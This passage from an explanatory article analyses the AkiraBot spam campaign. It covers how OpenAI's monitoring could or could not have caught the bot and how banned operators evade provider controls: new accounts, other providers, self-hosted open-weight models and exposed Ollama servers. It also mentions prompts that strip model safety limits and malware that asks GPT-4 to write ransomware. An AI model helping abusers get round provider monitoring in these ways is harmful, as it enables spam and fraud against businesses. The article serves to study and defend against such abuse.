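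OpenAI rewrote its policies in October 2025. A copy from that November bans any use of its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, uses the same words. The rule before the rewrite was about distributing the text, while the current one covers any use of the service for spam. AkiraBot would have broken both. But the older wording points to a practical difficulty, because the spam appeared on other people's websites, where OpenAI couldn't see it.

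### How long the bot went unnoticed

Goodin argued that the activity going unnoticed for four months showed that enforcement is "often reactive rather than proactive". Those four months end with the January 2025 logs, but SentinelLabs also found files dated up to about the time of its April report, so the bot may have used OpenAI's models for seven months. The wording of Ars Technica's subheading, "(at least) 4 months", allows for the longer period.

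Al-Sibai gives a third period, from September 2024 to February 2025, "when AkiraBot got caught", but doesn't give a source for the February date. SentinelLabs doesn't say when it contacted OpenAI, and OpenAI doesn't say when it disabled the key, so OpenAI could have acted within a day of hearing about the bot or taken weeks.

OpenAI's statement thanks SentinelOne for the research and doesn't mention any earlier suspicion, so the researchers probably found the bot first. OpenAI's own systems may have flagged the customer before then, but if so, OpenAI hadn't disabled the key in response.

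Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications, according to the change log in its usage policies. It then switched to monitoring for violations with automated and manual methods. In early 2021, it had clarified that it did not allow tools for generating tweets. Registration might have deterred a careless spammer, but a more careful one could have described AkiraBot as a marketing assistant, which is roughly how the bot's prompt described the model's role.

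### What OpenAI could have seen

A single AkiraBot request looked harmless because a real marketing agency might also request a marketing message for a named business. Unsolicited sales emails are legal in some countries, including the United States, if the sender follows certain rules. A model that refused to write them would also refuse many legitimate customers.

OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as translating a text or creating a website. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single requests. The report doesn't discuss AkiraBot, but its description of the gray zone fits AkiraBot well.

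OpenAI had described some of its monitoring two years earlier, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Automated classifiers looked for content that might break the rules, human reviewers checked the classifiers' work, and the company investigated unusual API traffic. A classifier that reads one message at a time would probably not have flagged a polite sales pitch. OpenAI had a better chance of catching AkiraBot through its traffic, where there were at least three things to look for.

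One was volume, but AkiraBot was a small customer. If it made one request for each of the 420,000 targeted sites over seven months, it made about 2,000 requests a day. At the earlier estimate of $113 for all the text, the operators spent about $16 a month, and even at the higher estimate of $680 they spent less than $100 a month. A legitimate app could use more. These sums also make Al-Sibai's complaint that OpenAI was taking spammers' money seem rather overblown, at least as an account of the company's motives.

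Another was that each version of the bot sent the same instructions over and over, changing little except the business. This is easy to detect, but most software that uses an LLM, including programs that write product descriptions for online shops, does the same.

The most telling sign was probably that AkiraBot requested pitches to businesses as varied as tea shops, roofers and dog groomers, all for the same cheap SEO service. A tea shop, by comparison, would ask for text about tea. Some marketing agencies would also fit AkiraBot's pattern, so it would justify a closer look but not an automatic ban. Anyone who then searched for the name Akira could have found reviews complaining about the spam.

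OpenAI has not published what it saw of AkiraBot's traffic, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed a clear warning. The criticism that enforcement was reactive seems accurate, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was careless, because finding this customer without outside help would have meant examining many innocent ones.

### Cases that OpenAI did catch

OpenAI has stopped other operations that were easier to notice. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, its February 2026 threat report, describes an API customer and a group of ChatGPT accounts that ran "Date Bait", a partly automated romance scam that was likely defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. The scammers asked ChatGPT for help connecting to OpenAI's API and had it write daily reports on how much to take from each victim. Some gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

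In its June 2025 threat report, OpenAI described people who used its models throughout a fake job application scheme, and noted that this "also increased their exposure". AkiraBot's operators exposed much less. As far as anyone has reported, they used OpenAI's models only to fill in a template, a narrow task they could describe as marketing.

Outside tips aren't unusual either. The same June report describes "Uncle Spam", an operation that posted on both sides of American political arguments. OpenAI banned its accounts after a lead from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta could see the posts and OpenAI could see the prompts, so each had information the other lacked. In the AkiraBot case, the outside information came from SentinelLabs, which had the bot's files and logs.

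The closest parallel to AkiraBot in that report is "High Five", in which a marketing company in the Philippines used ChatGPT to write thousands of short comments about politics. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted them, along with Facebook accounts that typically had no friends. Most of the comments that OpenAI found received no likes, replies or shares. Like AkiraBot, High Five was bulk posting by people with something to sell, but it didn't tailor its comments to individual businesses.

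### Why the key was a weak point

AkiraBot could vary its wording, sales domains and internet addresses, but every request to OpenAI had to include a valid key. SentinelLabs could use the keys to link the archives, but OpenAI could trace each key to a customer's account, payment details and other activity. Disabling a key stops every copy of the program that relies on it, wherever it is running.

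However, the customer may not be the spammer. Developers often leave keys in software by accident, and a thief who finds one can use it at the owner's expense. Al-Sibai wrote that AkiraBot's operators were "almost certainly" paying OpenAI. That is likely, but nobody has published evidence of who owned the keys. If the operators stole them, OpenAI's records would identify the person they stole from.

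Delamotte, who co-wrote the AkiraBot report, later helped develop a way to find malicious programs by searching for the API keys embedded in them. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, a talk by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro at SentinelLabs's 2025 conference, describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for scanning. API keys from a given provider share a recognisable pattern, so the team could search for it without knowing any particular key. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

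According to Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of these files were ordinary, non-malicious software whose developers had leaked their keys. A key in a file therefore shows that the program uses an LLM, but not for what purpose.

The researchers also searched for prompts stored in the files and had an LLM judge their intent, to separate the harmful programs from the rest. This led them to MalTerminal, a program that asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code giving an attacker remote control of a computer. They found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

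This method probably would not have caught AkiraBot. A prompt for ransomware is easy to recognise, but AkiraBot's prompt was for marketing messages. The search also needs a copy of the program. Malware often leaves one on its victims' computers, but AkiraBot ran on its operators' machines, and the businesses received only its messages.

### Ways around a disabled key

Losing a key was probably a nuisance for the operators. They could open another OpenAI account, perhaps with different payment details, and put its key into the program. OpenAI could look for similar behaviour from new customers, but it would again have to pick out one small marketing business among many.

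OpenAI's reports cover only the returns it noticed, but they show that banned users often try to come back. The company behind "High Five" apparently tried several times after its ban. An operation with likely links to Iran, which OpenAI shut down in August 2024, was using OpenAI's models again by June 2025. "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI disrupted in October 2024, also returned within a year. OpenAI says that large scam centres very often restart and change parts of their behaviour to avoid detection.

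Another option was to switch to a different company's model. A ban by one provider does little if the next one doesn't know about the customer. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI describes Chinese-speaking users who researched ways to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. They wanted a program to read web pages, build a list of email addresses and write something likely to interest each recipient, a design much like AkiraBot's. OpenAI banned their accounts but couldn't tell whether they had gone ahead with another model.

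The operators could also have run an open-weight model themselves, without a provider. OpenAI publishes some, and Paganini reports that a ransomware program called PromptLock used one of them, gpt-oss:20b, to write its code. AkiraBot's task was much easier. At 2,000 messages a day and 200 tokens per message, its model would have needed to generate 400,000 tokens a day, or fewer than five a second. An ordinary gaming computer can run a small model faster than that.

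A spammer may not even need their own computer to run an open-weight model. Ollama is a free program for running these models, and by default only the computer it runs on can use it. Some owners change this setting and leave their models open to anyone on the internet. *Silent Brothers*, which SentinelLabs published in January 2026, reports that SentinelLabs and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 computers exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days.

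Not all 175,108 machines were available on any given day. The scans found 36% of them only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. SentinelLabs puts the persistent core at about 23,000 machines. A smaller group of about 5,000 combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%, so those would probably be the most useful to a spammer.

SentinelLabs names spam as one possible use of these machines. The owner pays for the electricity, and usually nobody is watching for abuse. SentinelLabs also found at least 201 machines with instructions that removed the model's safety limits, but a spammer like AkiraBot's operator wouldn't need those, since ordinary models will write sales pitches.

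The study measured the opportunity for abuse and doesn't report any spam from these machines or connect them to AkiraBot, whose known versions all used OpenAI. The operators' bill was perhaps $16 a month, so they had little to gain from generating text for free on strangers' computers, which might disappear overnight. A model that no company could switch off would have been more attractive to them, but they could have run one on a single computer of their own.

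The rest of the bot didn't depend on OpenAI, so the operators could also have gone back to their old fixed text and kept sending spam without an LLM. A shared proxy login was another weak point, but SentinelLabs doesn't report whether the proxy and CAPTCHA-solving companies took any action.

### The operators after April 2025

There is no public sign of the operators after April 2025. SentinelLabs expected the campaign to keep evolving as website hosts improved their defences, but no follow-up has documented a new version, and the AI Incident Database entry records no later activity. OpenAI's threat reports of June 2025, October 2025 and February 2026 don't include AkiraBot or any other campaign selling SEO among their case studies.

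This is weak evidence that the operators stopped. OpenAI publishes only some examples of what it disrupts, and it might not consider a small SEO spammer worth a case study. Without new files or logs, reporters also had little reason to return to the story. If the operators adopted a third brand name and bought new domains, the owner of Fern & Kettle would see only another SEO pitch.
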